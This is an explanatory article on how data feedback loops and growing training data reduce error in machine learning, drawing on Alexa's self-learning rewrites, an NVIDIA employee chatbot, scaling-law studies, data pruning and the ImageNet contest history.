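# How data feedback loops reduce error rates in machine learning, and what limits them in safety-critical perception

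## What is a data feedback loop?

A data feedback loop is a cycle in which people use a machine learning system, its operators record and label the failures, and the next version trains on them. Developers of voice assistants, chatbots and self-driving cars use such loops. A loop can run for months without lowering the error rate (the share of cases in which the system is wrong).

Data feedback loops are also commonly called "data flywheels" or "data engines". "Data flywheel" comes from business writing, where the image is of a heavy wheel that turns a little faster with each push. Collins, in *Turning the Flywheel*, describes how Amazon adopted the idea in 2001. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* applies it to machine learning, where adoption of a product brings user data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. "Data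 engine" is Tesla's term. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* traces it to the company's Autonomy Day in 2019, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) quotes Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, as saying "you spin this data engine loop over and over". Companies that sell the tools tend to define the loop as one that works. NVIDIA's *Data Flywheel*, for example, defines it as "a self-improving loop", which excludes loops that fail to improve anything.

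A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. In speech recognition, an example is a recording, and its label (the correct answer) is the words the speaker said. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. A model could do this by memorising the examples, so the aim is generalization, which means giving right answers on cases that were not in the training data. Generalization depends on the distribution, which is the mix of cases and how often each occurs. For speech, this includes the speakers' accents, the rooms they speak in and the songs they ask for. A model usually does worse when the distribution in use differs from the one it was trained on.

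### The loop, step by step

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a data feedback loop for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The loop uses requests that go wrong, such as a failed request for the band Imagine Dragons.

1. *Use.* A customer says "play imagine dragons", the speech recogniser outputs "play maj and dragons", and Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up. Others say it again more clearly, and the music starts.
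2. *Logging.* Amazon stores both requests and the replies without the customer's identity. The study drew on three months of such logs from millions of customers, cut into sessions in which no more than 45 seconds separate one request from the next.
3. *Selection.* Most requests go well and need no repair. A session counts as a failure if the customer ends it with "stop", or walks away after Alexa could not handle the request. Every other session counts as a success.
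4. *Labelling.* Nobody at Amazon types in the right answer. The customer's own second attempt serves as the correction.
5. *Retraining.* A daily job recomputes the list of corrections from the newest logs.
6. *Testing.* Annotators judged 5,679 of the proposed rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. An automatic check also removes any rewrite that fails significantly more often than the original request.
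7. *Release.* Alexa applied the rewrites for some customers and not for others. Over a little more than two weeks, the rate of failed requests fell by more than 30%. Customers then use the new version, and the logs fill up again.

The labelling step is where the ingenuity went, because a single second attempt proves little. (Someone who can't get Imagine Dragons may just ask for pop music.) The method therefore pools sessions across customers. Take a request *s* and some other request *t* that customers make after it. The method accepts *t* as a correction for *s* only if

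$$P(\text{success}\mid t)\cdot\sum_{n} P_n(t\mid s) \;>\; P(\text{success}\mid s),$$

where $P_n(t\mid s)$ is the chance of getting from *s* to *t* in exactly *n* steps. In words, *t* has to be a request that many people reach from *s* and that then tends to work, and going by way of *t* has to beat leaving *s* alone. If several requests pass, the highest score wins.

The loop can still produce bad rewrites, such as one that turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request had often failed during the months in the logs, so customers had settled for something similar. The loop can therefore learn from requests that customers accepted as substitutes for what they wanted.

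Step five is also only loosely "retraining", because the speech recogniser never changes. It still produces "maj and dragons", and a lookup table swaps in the better request before the next stage of the software interprets it. The 30% fall covers failed requests of every cause, including customers' own slips, so it does not measure speech recognition error alone. Amazon's gain held up in a later version. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a system in six languages, refreshed daily, that cut failures by up to 31.22% against its baseline in a test of nearly six weeks.

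In *The Gift of Feedback*, Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues at Google (2023) trained a speech recogniser directly on corrections that users made on their own devices. They used federated learning, in which each device computes an update to the model and the recordings stay on the device. Recognition of new terms improved. Training on new corrections can make the model worse at what it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so much of their work went into keeping quality steady on ordinary speech.

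### Three ways for training data to grow

Engineers can collect new data on purpose. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year operating robots by remote control to build the robotics dataset DROID, which contains 76,000 recorded movements. Engineers can also gather existing data from the web, which is far cheaper. The same survey cites an estimate that a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a model of images and text, while the largest remote-control robot datasets hold about one year of experience. Deployed systems can also produce data, such as the requests that Alexa fails to handle.

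A data feedback loop, in the strict sense, requires data from deployment. Web data and purpose-built datasets can greatly lower error before anyone has used the system, so a falling error rate alongside a growing dataset does not by itself show that a feedback loop is working.

One model's history can include more than one of these. Peter Gao, an early engineer at the self-driving company Cruise, recounts in The Gradient's *Lessons From Deploying Deep Learning To Production* that the first machine learning model on Cruise's cars was trained on open-source data. Problems accumulated in use, and about six months later the team shipped a replacement trained on randomly chosen recordings from its own vehicles. Because the model's failures didn't influence which recordings were chosen, this was still closer to ordinary collection. The loop closed when the team found that the model did badly on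 rainy days, which are rare in San Francisco, and on green traffic cones, which are rarer than orange ones. The team labelled more examples of each and retrained the model, and performance improved. Gao estimates that careful choice of difficult or rare data solved around 90% of the problems. His account is specific, but it is an engineer's recollection with no error rates, and he now runs a company that sells tools for fixing datasets.

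### What users give back

Explicit feedback is a judgment or correction that the user intends as feedback, such as a thumbs-down or an edited transcript. Speech systems have long let users give it. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) lists interfaces that let users pick from several candidate transcripts, fix the text by touch, or repeat the misrecognised part. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which engineers infer a judgment, such as a repeated request, an abandoned task, or a driver taking the wheel from an automated system. The two can be hard to distinguish. Ponnusamy and colleagues count "stop" as explicit, although a user may also say it for an unrelated reason, such as a ringing phone.

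Good feedback is fast, cheap to collect, correct and plentiful, but getting all four at once is hard. Explicit feedback tends to be scarce. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from logs of people talking to a chatbot, and in about 82% of them the user's next message gave no explicit feedback. Another 17% contained negative feedback, but some of that was unjustified, such as complaints after the model had rightly refused a request. Who gives the feedback also matters. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two large sets of chatbot logs, one of them from people who had come to evaluate models. Their conversations were shorter and had more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those of people doing everyday work, so a loop built on their complaints would train a model on conversations that don't represent everyday use.

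The cost of labeling varies greatly with the task. In Gao's examples, forecasting is cheap because the eventual outcome provides the label, while medical scans are expensive because a radiologist has to label them. *Physical AI* similarly reports that feedback loops in robotics have worked best where success is easy to detect. Early projects focused on grasping because a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding an object, and one project logged more than 800,000 attempts on up to 14 robots.

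### A measured loop at NVIDIA

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a feedback loop around NVInfo AI, a chatbot that answers questions for NVIDIA's more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of several specialised experts, such as those for holidays, company finance and IT help, and another component rephrases the question into search terms. Both can make mistakes. For example, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the expert on public holidays instead of the one on company policy. The rephraser expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", though RESS stands for Real Estate and Site Services.

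In three months the employees left 729 positive and 495 negative ratings, or about one rating for every twenty queries at roughly 2,000 queries a week. Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the negative ratings (5.25%) to the router. They checked 250 negative ratings by hand for rephrasing errors and found ten. From this they estimated that rephrasing errors caused about 3.2% of all negative ratings, although ten in 250 is 4%. The remaining 91.5% fell outside the two categories they set out to fix.

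For the router, they added 32 corrected examples to 729 others and trained a much smaller language model, with 8 billion internal numbers instead of 70 billion. Accuracy stayed at 96%, while the time per question fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. For the rephraser, ten failures were far too few to train on, so they had a larger model generate about 5,000 artificial examples patterned on four of them. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, so the error rate fell from 26.2% to 22.5%. They had set aside a tenth of the artificial examples for testing, so the gain amounts to fewer than twenty more correct answers in about 500 questions.

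This loop made one component faster at the same accuracy and another modestly more accurate. These results come from test sets, not a new count of complaints, and are more modest than the flywheel image suggests. Collecting the ratings took little effort, but Shukla and colleagues describe manual review as the bottleneck that slowed the whole cycle.

### Measures of error

Image classifiers rank their guesses about what a picture shows, and the two standard measures of error use this ranking. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the first guess differs from the label, and top-5 error is the share for which the label is not among the first five guesses. The more lenient top-5 measure exists because a picture may show several objects but have only one label. For example, a photograph of a dog on a sofa may be labeled only "sofa".

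Speech recognition uses the word error rate. It compares the output with a correct transcript and counts the fewest word changes that turn one into the other:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the recogniser substituted, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. If "play imagine dragons" is transcribed as "play maj and dragons", "maj" is a substitution for "imagine" and "and" is an insertion, so the rate is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 67%. The rate can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions. Every word counts equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

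*EvolveCaptions* (2025) applies this measure to a small, fast loop. Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers read aloud in five rounds and recorded extra phrases between rounds, a median of about four and a half minutes of speech each. After each batch of recordings, the system updated that speaker's own model in under a minute. The median word error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%. The scripts differed from round to round, which makes the rounds harder to compare, but by the last round every speaker's model also outperformed two fixed models on the same speech.

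Translation has no single right answer, so its usual measure, BLEU, scores overlap with a human translation:

$$\text{BLEU}=B\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Each $p_n$ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human version, and *B* is a penalty below 1 for output that is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A higher score is better, but the score isn't an error rate, because a good translation worded differently from the human version scores poorly.

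### Perception and planning

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into perception and planning. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene, such as where the lanes run, what colour the traffic light is, where each pedestrian is and how fast each car is moving. Planning uses that description to decide what the car does. Some newer systems train one network to do both, but the distinction still helps in sorting failures. Suppose a driver brakes because the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist. Perception may have missed the cyclist, or it may have detected the cyclist and planning misjudged the gap. The driver's takeover looks the same in both cases, but each needs a different label for retraining.

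The two main kinds of perception error are missed detections, where the system fails to report a real object, and false detections, where it reports an object that isn't there. Engineers can trade one for the other by changing how confident the system must be before it reports an object. If they lower that threshold, the system detects more pedestrians but also reports more objects that don't exist, and the car may brake for them in moving traffic. A single error rate doesn't show how engineers made this trade-off or how long each error lasted. Duration matters because missing a pedestrian in one camera frame may be harmless, but missing the same pedestrian for two seconds may not be.

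### Data size before the loops

The idea that more data can matter more than a better algorithm is older than any of these systems. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tried to improve a grammar checker by training existing methods on far more text before designing new ones. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". No one had to label the examples, because well-edited text already contains the right word. They used up to a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. Later researchers describe such curves with power laws. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst of their methods trained on about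 20 million words beat the best trained on one million.

Two of Banko and Brill's side experiments are directly relevant to feedback loops, although their study had no loop because no users reported mistakes. In one, a group of ten classifiers selected the examples that most needed a human label. Choosing only examples on which the classifiers disagreed skewed the sample too far towards hard cases, so Banko and Brill filled half of it at random. In the other, the classifiers supplied the labels wherever all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", error fell from 3.8% to 2.9% as the automatically labelled data grew to 100 million words, then rose to 4.1% at 500 million. When all the labels were correct, error fell to 1.2% with a billion words.

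They also looked at the errors that remained after training on a billion words. In a sample of one method's errors, 57% involved an informative word that never appeared in the training text, which more text could fix. Another 42% were cases like "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words don't settle whether "your" or "you're" is right. No amount of extra text would have helped with those, because the method looked only at nearby words.

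## How fast does error fall as training data grows?

In Banko and Brill's experiments, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in text. Later researchers have more often found that every tenfold increase removes the same *proportion* of the error. If ten times the data takes a system from 20% error to 10%, the next tenfold increase takes it to 5%, and the one after that to 2.5%. A relation of this kind is a power law, and its usual form is

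$$\text{error} = a\,m^{-b} + c$$

where *m* is the amount of training data, counted in examples, words or hours. The exponent *b* sets how fast error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the first term by $2^{-b}$, so with an exponent of 0.3 each doubling removes about 19% of it. The factor *a* sets the height of the curve, and a better method usually has a smaller one. The constant *c* is the irreducible error, which remains however much data engineers add. When *c* is zero, a plot of error against data with both axes on logarithmic scales is a straight line of slope −*b*. When *c* is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

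A real learning curve follows the power law only in its middle region. With too little data, the model does no better than guessing, and extra examples barely help. With enough data, the curve flattens as it approaches *c*. Some of the remaining error comes from inputs that don't contain the answer, such as a photograph too dark to show its subject. Wrong labels in the test data also add to it, because a correct answer that disagrees with the label counts as an error.

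### The Baidu experiments

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured such curves for translation, image recognition, speech recognition and language modelling. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. An exponent of 0.5 means that halving the typical error takes four times as much data, as when estimating how often a coin lands heads by flipping it repeatedly. The measured exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, so error fell much more slowly than theory had predicted.

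Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset and trained models on successively larger subsets, each about twice the size of the last. They tested every model for a task on the same held-out examples. For each subset, they also searched for the best model size, because a model that is too small stops improving even when given more data. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The project took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

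The image experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with between one and 800 training pictures per category. Below about 25 pictures per category, the models performed close to random guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time. Above that, error followed a power law. None of the real tasks reached the irreducible region, where more data no longer reduces error, although Hestness and colleagues found one in toy problems.

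### How much data halves the error

If *c* is zero, multiplying the data by *k* multiplies the error by $k^{-b}$, so halving the error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data. The third column of the table shows this multiple. The last two columns show the multiple needed to go from an illustrative 10% error to 5% when some of that 10% is irreducible.

| What counts as an error | Exponent *b* | Data to halve error, *c* = 0 | From 10% to 5%, *c* = 2% | From 10% to 5%, *c* = 4% |
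|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times | 2,100 times | 1.2 million times |
| Images: top-1 | 0.309 | 9 times | 24 times | 330 times |
| Images: top-5 | 0.488 | 4 times | 7 times | 39 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times | 27 times | 400 times |

The largest speech dataset in the study held 11,940 hours, so halving the error from there would take about 120,000 hours. Halving the translation error would take about a billion sentence pairs, up from 4.5 million. If *c* is zero, reducing error tenfold would take about 1,700 times as much data for top-1 image error, 2,200 times for speech and 65 million times for translation.

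The translation figure is the least certain. Its exponent of 0.128 is a projection from the later part of the curve, and when an exponent is this small, a slight change in it greatly changes the amount of data needed to halve the error. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) reviews later translation experiments that found exponents from 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the language pair. With those exponents, halving the error would take between four and seven times as much data, though for a different measure of error.

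The two rows for images come from the same models and the same pictures, but top-5 error fell faster than top-1 error. The exponent therefore depends on the error measure as well as the task, and fast improvement on a lenient measure doesn't guarantee fast improvement on a strict one.

### What the constant does

More data reduces only the first term of the formula, which explains the last two columns of the table. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 10% of characters wrong and 2 points of that are irreducible. To reach 5%, the reducible part has to fall from 8 points to 3, which takes 27 times the data instead of the 10 times it would take with no irreducible error. If 4 points are irreducible, the reducible part has to fall from 6 to 1. If 5 points or more are irreducible, no finite amount of data is enough.

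In general, going from error *E* to half of it takes

$$k=\left(\frac{E-c}{E/2-c}\right)^{1/b}$$

times the data. An engineer who wants to use this for planning needs to know *c*, and the curve reveals *c* only once it starts to flatten. Before that, a steep curve with a high floor can look much like a shallow curve with no floor. In the translation experiments, models of two fixed sizes had exponents of 0.360 and 0.300 when Hestness and colleagues fitted a constant along with the power law. Choosing the best model size at each step removed that floor, which came from the models' limited capacity, and the projected exponent dropped to 0.128.

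Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, dealt with this by giving model size its own term. In the notation used here, with *N* for the number of parameters, the core of their formula is

$$\text{error} \approx a\,m^{-b} + d\,N^{-e} + c$$

They put it inside another function so that error starts at the level of random guessing. They fitted the result only to small models trained on ImageNet and on a large collection of Wikipedia text, with at most a sixteenth of the larger models' parameters and an eighth of their data. It predicted the larger models' errors to within about 5%. This is good evidence that engineers can forecast error a few doublings ahead, though some of the multiples in the table are much larger than this eightfold increase in data.

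Some curves are so shallow that *c* hardly matters. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.03 for satellite images, from training sets of 5,000 to a million images. At that exponent, halving the reducible part of the model's loss (the quantity training is designed to minimise) would take around ten billion times the data.

### Do better methods change the slope?

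In the Baidu experiments, better designs moved the error curve down without making it steeper. Two speech recognisers with very different structures had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296, and two word-level language models with different designs had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070. Changing the training procedure for a character-level language model lowered its curve by about 5% and left the slope almost the same. If this pattern holds, a better design reduces error as much as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor. At the exponents in the table, a design that cuts error by 10% has the same effect as using about 1.4 times as much data in speech recognition and 2.3 times as much in translation.

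Hestness and colleagues compared different designs only in speech and language, which is a narrow base for a general rule. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) provides a wider test, with 71 learning curves from nine methods on eight spreadsheet-style datasets. On seven of the eight, a single exponent for all the methods fitted nearly as well as a separate exponent for each. The exponent varied far more between datasets than between methods. The shared exponent was 0.18 for a weather dataset and 0.0055 for one about delivery times, where extra data barely reduced error.

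*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent, which sets how fast error falls as training data grows, can depend on how the network learns and how engineers prepare the data.

### What random subsets leave out

Hestness and colleagues shuffled the data so that every subset would have the same mix of cases as the whole. This is a good way to measure the effect of quantity, but it removes most of what defines a feedback loop. Nobody used the models, and their errors had no influence on which examples came next. A model trained on 100,000 photographs received another 100,000 random ones, including many like those it already classified correctly.

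The test data were also close to the training data. Models were usually scored on the dataset's own validation set or on a held-out part of the dataset. Translation was a partial exception, since the models trained on one collection of text and were tested on separate sets of news sentences. The exponents therefore describe how fast error falls when the dataset grows but the kinds of case the model meets stay the same. If new kinds appear in use, adding random samples from the old source may not help with them at all.

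With a feedback loop, error could fall faster or slower than these curves show. The loop's data are targeted, so each example should be more informative. But its labels may be wrong, as when Alexa's customers settled for a substitute, and a training set full of past failures no longer matches the mix of cases users bring.

### Language models after 2017

Researchers usually measure language models by cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the actual next word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that this loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095. Sorscher and colleagues point out that this is slow, since ten times the data lowered the loss only from about 3.4 to 2.8.

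In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) examined how to spend a fixed computing budget and concluded that developers should increase model size and training data together. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives Chinchilla's data exponent as 0.28, three times Kaplan's. The difference could arise because Hoffmann's formula includes a constant for the loss that more data can't remove, while Kaplan's formula for data does not. If a curve has such a constant, fitting a straight line to it on logarithmic axes gives an apparent exponent equal to the true exponent, *b*, multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. An exponent of 0.28 would therefore appear to be about 0.09 if a third of the loss were reducible.

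Theorists disagree about where the exponent comes from. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) ties it to two measurable properties of text, while *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the many patterns that each appear rarely in the data. According to *Neural Scaling Universality*, the exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from the statistics of language matches early training, but later training follows a steeper curve with an exponent of about one third.

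*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) offers a different explanation for the one-third exponent. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. In small artificial models, loss fell with an exponent of one third whenever the models had to learn to put nearly all the softmax probability on a few options, even when the data contained no power law. This matters for speeding up a feedback loop, because a different mix of examples might make the curve steeper if the data determine its slope, but might only lower the curve if softmax does.

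AI companies have recently begun to publish loss curves, but these plot loss against date rather than the amount of training data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on the company's own code, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of additional data.

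The lowest achievable loss is also unknown here. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach it, while each small reduction corresponds to a larger gain in ability. Loss is still useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training on text, as Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### Beating the power law by choosing the data

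A power law with a small exponent implies that most new examples are redundant. Sorscher and colleagues noted that cutting error from 3% to 2% can take ten times the data if engineers gather it at random, and asked whether a few well-chosen examples could achieve the same reduction. They trained a model briefly, used it to rank every example by difficulty, discarded the easier ones, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

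In their mathematical model of a simple classifier, this can turn the power law into exponential decay, where each fixed *number* of extra examples removes a fixed proportion of the error. Two conditions have to hold:

- The fraction kept must shrink as the pool of examples grows. Always keeping the hardest 20%, say, gives a better start but eventually the same exponent as random data.
- The ranking must be accurate. If the ranking model's boundary between the two classes is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

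Experiments on three image datasets, including ImageNet, showed error falling faster than a power law over part of the range. But the practical gain on ImageNet was modest. Sorscher and colleagues could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, and most of the ranking methods that had worked on small datasets did badly. Every method also made the categories more unequal in size, so the researchers had to partly rebalance them, much as Banko and Brill had done with their hard-case sample.

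These curves count only the examples a model trains on, not the larger pool they were selected from. That pool has to grow much faster than the selected set. Most ranking methods also need a label for every example in the pool, so selection saves computing time but no labelling. Sorscher and colleagues therefore built a method that needs no labels. It groups similar pictures and treats those far from every group's centre as hard. This is closer to what a feedback loop needs, because a deployed system can record far more than people can label.

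*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the larger claim that data selection can beat power-law scaling. It argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails once engineers keep about 30% of the data or less. Exponential gains depend on keeping an ever smaller fraction, so the method would fail in the range where those gains are supposed to appear. Sorscher and colleagues' own result about imperfect rankings also suggests that the gains would not last. Selection can clearly reduce the amount of data needed, but the evidence that it can keep beating the power law is weak.

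When data are scarce, a model learns more from easy examples than from hard ones, because the easy ones teach it the basics. Sorscher and colleagues found this in theory and in an experiment, and *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves a version of it. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) add that the choice between easy and hard examples also depends on the quality of the labels. They had a model label ImageNet pictures and then select some of them for training. Keeping the easy pictures worked better when that model had learned from only 160,000 pictures, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

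Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, came closer to a real feedback loop. They trained an image classifier on generated pictures until its accuracy stopped improving. An image generator then produced more of the kinds of pictures the classifier was least certain about, and training resumed on the enlarged set. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the classifier beat earlier work using an eighth as many generated pictures. The classifier's weaknesses guided the choice of new training data, but they were identified from its uncertainty rather than from failures in use.

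Selecting training examples can also improve average accuracy but fall short on the hardest cases. Dohmatob and colleagues compare published results for one language model on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model got 56.7% correct after training on 1,000 carefully selected examples, and 50.2% after training on 114,000 less selected ones. On the hardest questions, 1,000 examples gave only 28.4%, 114,000 gave 47.9% and a million gave 64.9%. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, as 10,000 examples from another source gave 52.1%, more than the 114,000 did. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model already had most of the skills for ordinary questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine them, but that it lacked the basics for the hardest questions and needed many more examples to learn them.

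## What lowered error in image recognition?

The experiments described so far varied the training data and held most other things steady. The best-known fall in error in image recognition happened the other way round: the data stayed fixed while network designs and computers improved. It took place on ImageNet, which has more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories when counted in full. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly contest on the usual 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training pictures. Every team trained on the same pictures, and the organisers scored every entry on the same held-out test set. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives these winning errors:

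| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong by the same measure. ResNet was the first winner to do better, and the organisers ended the classification contest after 2017.

AlexNet, built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, was a neural network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts its error at 15%, slightly below the figure in the table, and the runner-up's at 26%. Extra data can't explain a gap of about ten points between two entries in the same contest, so most of it must come from the method and the hardware. The method still needed a large dataset, because a network of that size easily memorises its examples, even when there are 1.2 million of them. To counter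 this, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on altered copies of the pictures and switched off random parts of the network during training. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, credits the training data, efficient software and graphics chips together.

### Better networks, same pictures

*MAPS* (2026) lists networks that all trained on the same 1.2 million pictures. AlexNet has a top-1 error of 43.5%, and ConvNeXt-Base, a much later design, has 15.9%, so error fell by nearly two thirds without more training data. Larger networks aren't the main reason either. EfficientNet-B0 has a top-1 error of 22.3%, about half of AlexNet's, with less than a tenth of its parameters.

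Computing power is harder to separate from design, because many of the better designs were practical only on faster chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks how much computation a network needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. At the rate of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, computation would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

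Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used a statistical model to divide progress on ImageNet between computing power, data and algorithms. It found that algorithms were roughly as important as computing power. It estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Most of the new algorithms reduced the computation needed, but did much less to reduce the number of images required.

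Deployment feedback played almost no part in lowering these error rates. Researchers studied the errors of each year's networks and changed the networks in response. Nobody put AlexNet into a product, logged its mistakes and added the corrected pictures to ImageNet.

### 300 million noisy labels

By 2017 the largest networks had grown greatly but still trained on a million pictures collected around 2011. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) asked what would happen if the data grew as well. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. For instance, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses had the label "tortoise". The categories also varied greatly in size, with more than two million pictures of flowers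 and 131 of train conductors.

Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on the JFT-300M images, then continued training it on ImageNet. Its top-1 error was 20.8%, against 22.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Top-5 error fell from 6.1% to 5.3%. The dataset contains some near-duplicates of ImageNet's test images, but removing them from the test left the gap about the same.

This is a small improvement for 250 times the data. If Hestness and colleagues' exponent for top-1 error held over that range, 250 times as many ordinary ImageNet pictures would remove about four fifths of the error, whereas the web images removed about 8%. The web images were a poor substitute for more ImageNet pictures because they differed in their categories and the quality of their labels. Training also covered only four of the roughly ten passes through the data in the full schedule, and those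 four took two months on 50 graphics chips.

The gains were clearer in object detection, where a network has to find each object as well as name it. On the PASCAL VOC test, training first on the web images instead of ImageNet raised the score for cars from 81.0 to 89.3 out of 100, and for people from 79.5 to 86.4. Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, as scores had in Banko and Brill's work on text. Having more categories made little difference. With 30 million images, a network trained on 18,291 categories scored 31.9 on another detection test, and one trained on about 1,000 scored 31.2. The extra images helped larger networks more, adding 3 points to the score of a 152-layer network and 1.9 to that of a 50-layer one.

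JFT-300M does contain some deployment feedback. It derives from the data behind Google's image search, and its labelling algorithm used user feedback as well as the text and links of web pages. Sun and colleagues did not measure how much the user feedback contributed. That feedback was also unrelated to the mistakes of the network they were training, so this was data collection rather than a feedback loop.

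### Unlabelled pictures and captions

Later work reduced the need for human labels. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), one network learned from ImageNet and then labelled web images, and a second network trained on both. In one comparison, the largest network reached a top-1 error of 13.6% with images from JFT and 13.8% with images from Flickr, so the source of the images mattered little at that size. The smallest, EfficientNet-B0, reached 21.9% with JFT and 20.1% with Flickr. EfficientNet-B0 has an error of 22.3% in *MAPS*, where it trained on ImageNet alone, although the training procedures differed.

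The web also supplies pictures with text beside them, and a network can learn by matching each picture to its caption. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, began with a network that Meta trained on 5.4 billion such pairs. They compared it with two networks that had learned from pictures alone, giving all three the same further training in object detection. On a test that includes sketches, cartoons and paintings, the network trained on captions scored 42.5, and the others scored 31.9 and 22.0. The three also differed in design, so the captions may not deserve all the credit. Still, the size of the gap suggests that captioned web data helps most on pictures unlike those in the usual training sets. (A related weakness of ImageNet networks, their lower accuracy on newly collected test pictures, comes up in a later section.)

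### Wrong labels as a ceiling

ImageNet's labels now limit what a score on it can show. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers use to report accuracy, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of these photographs, 2,763 showed one category but had the label of another, 1,387 showed several categories but had a label that matched none of them, and 1,886 showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A third of all the photographs had more than one valid label.

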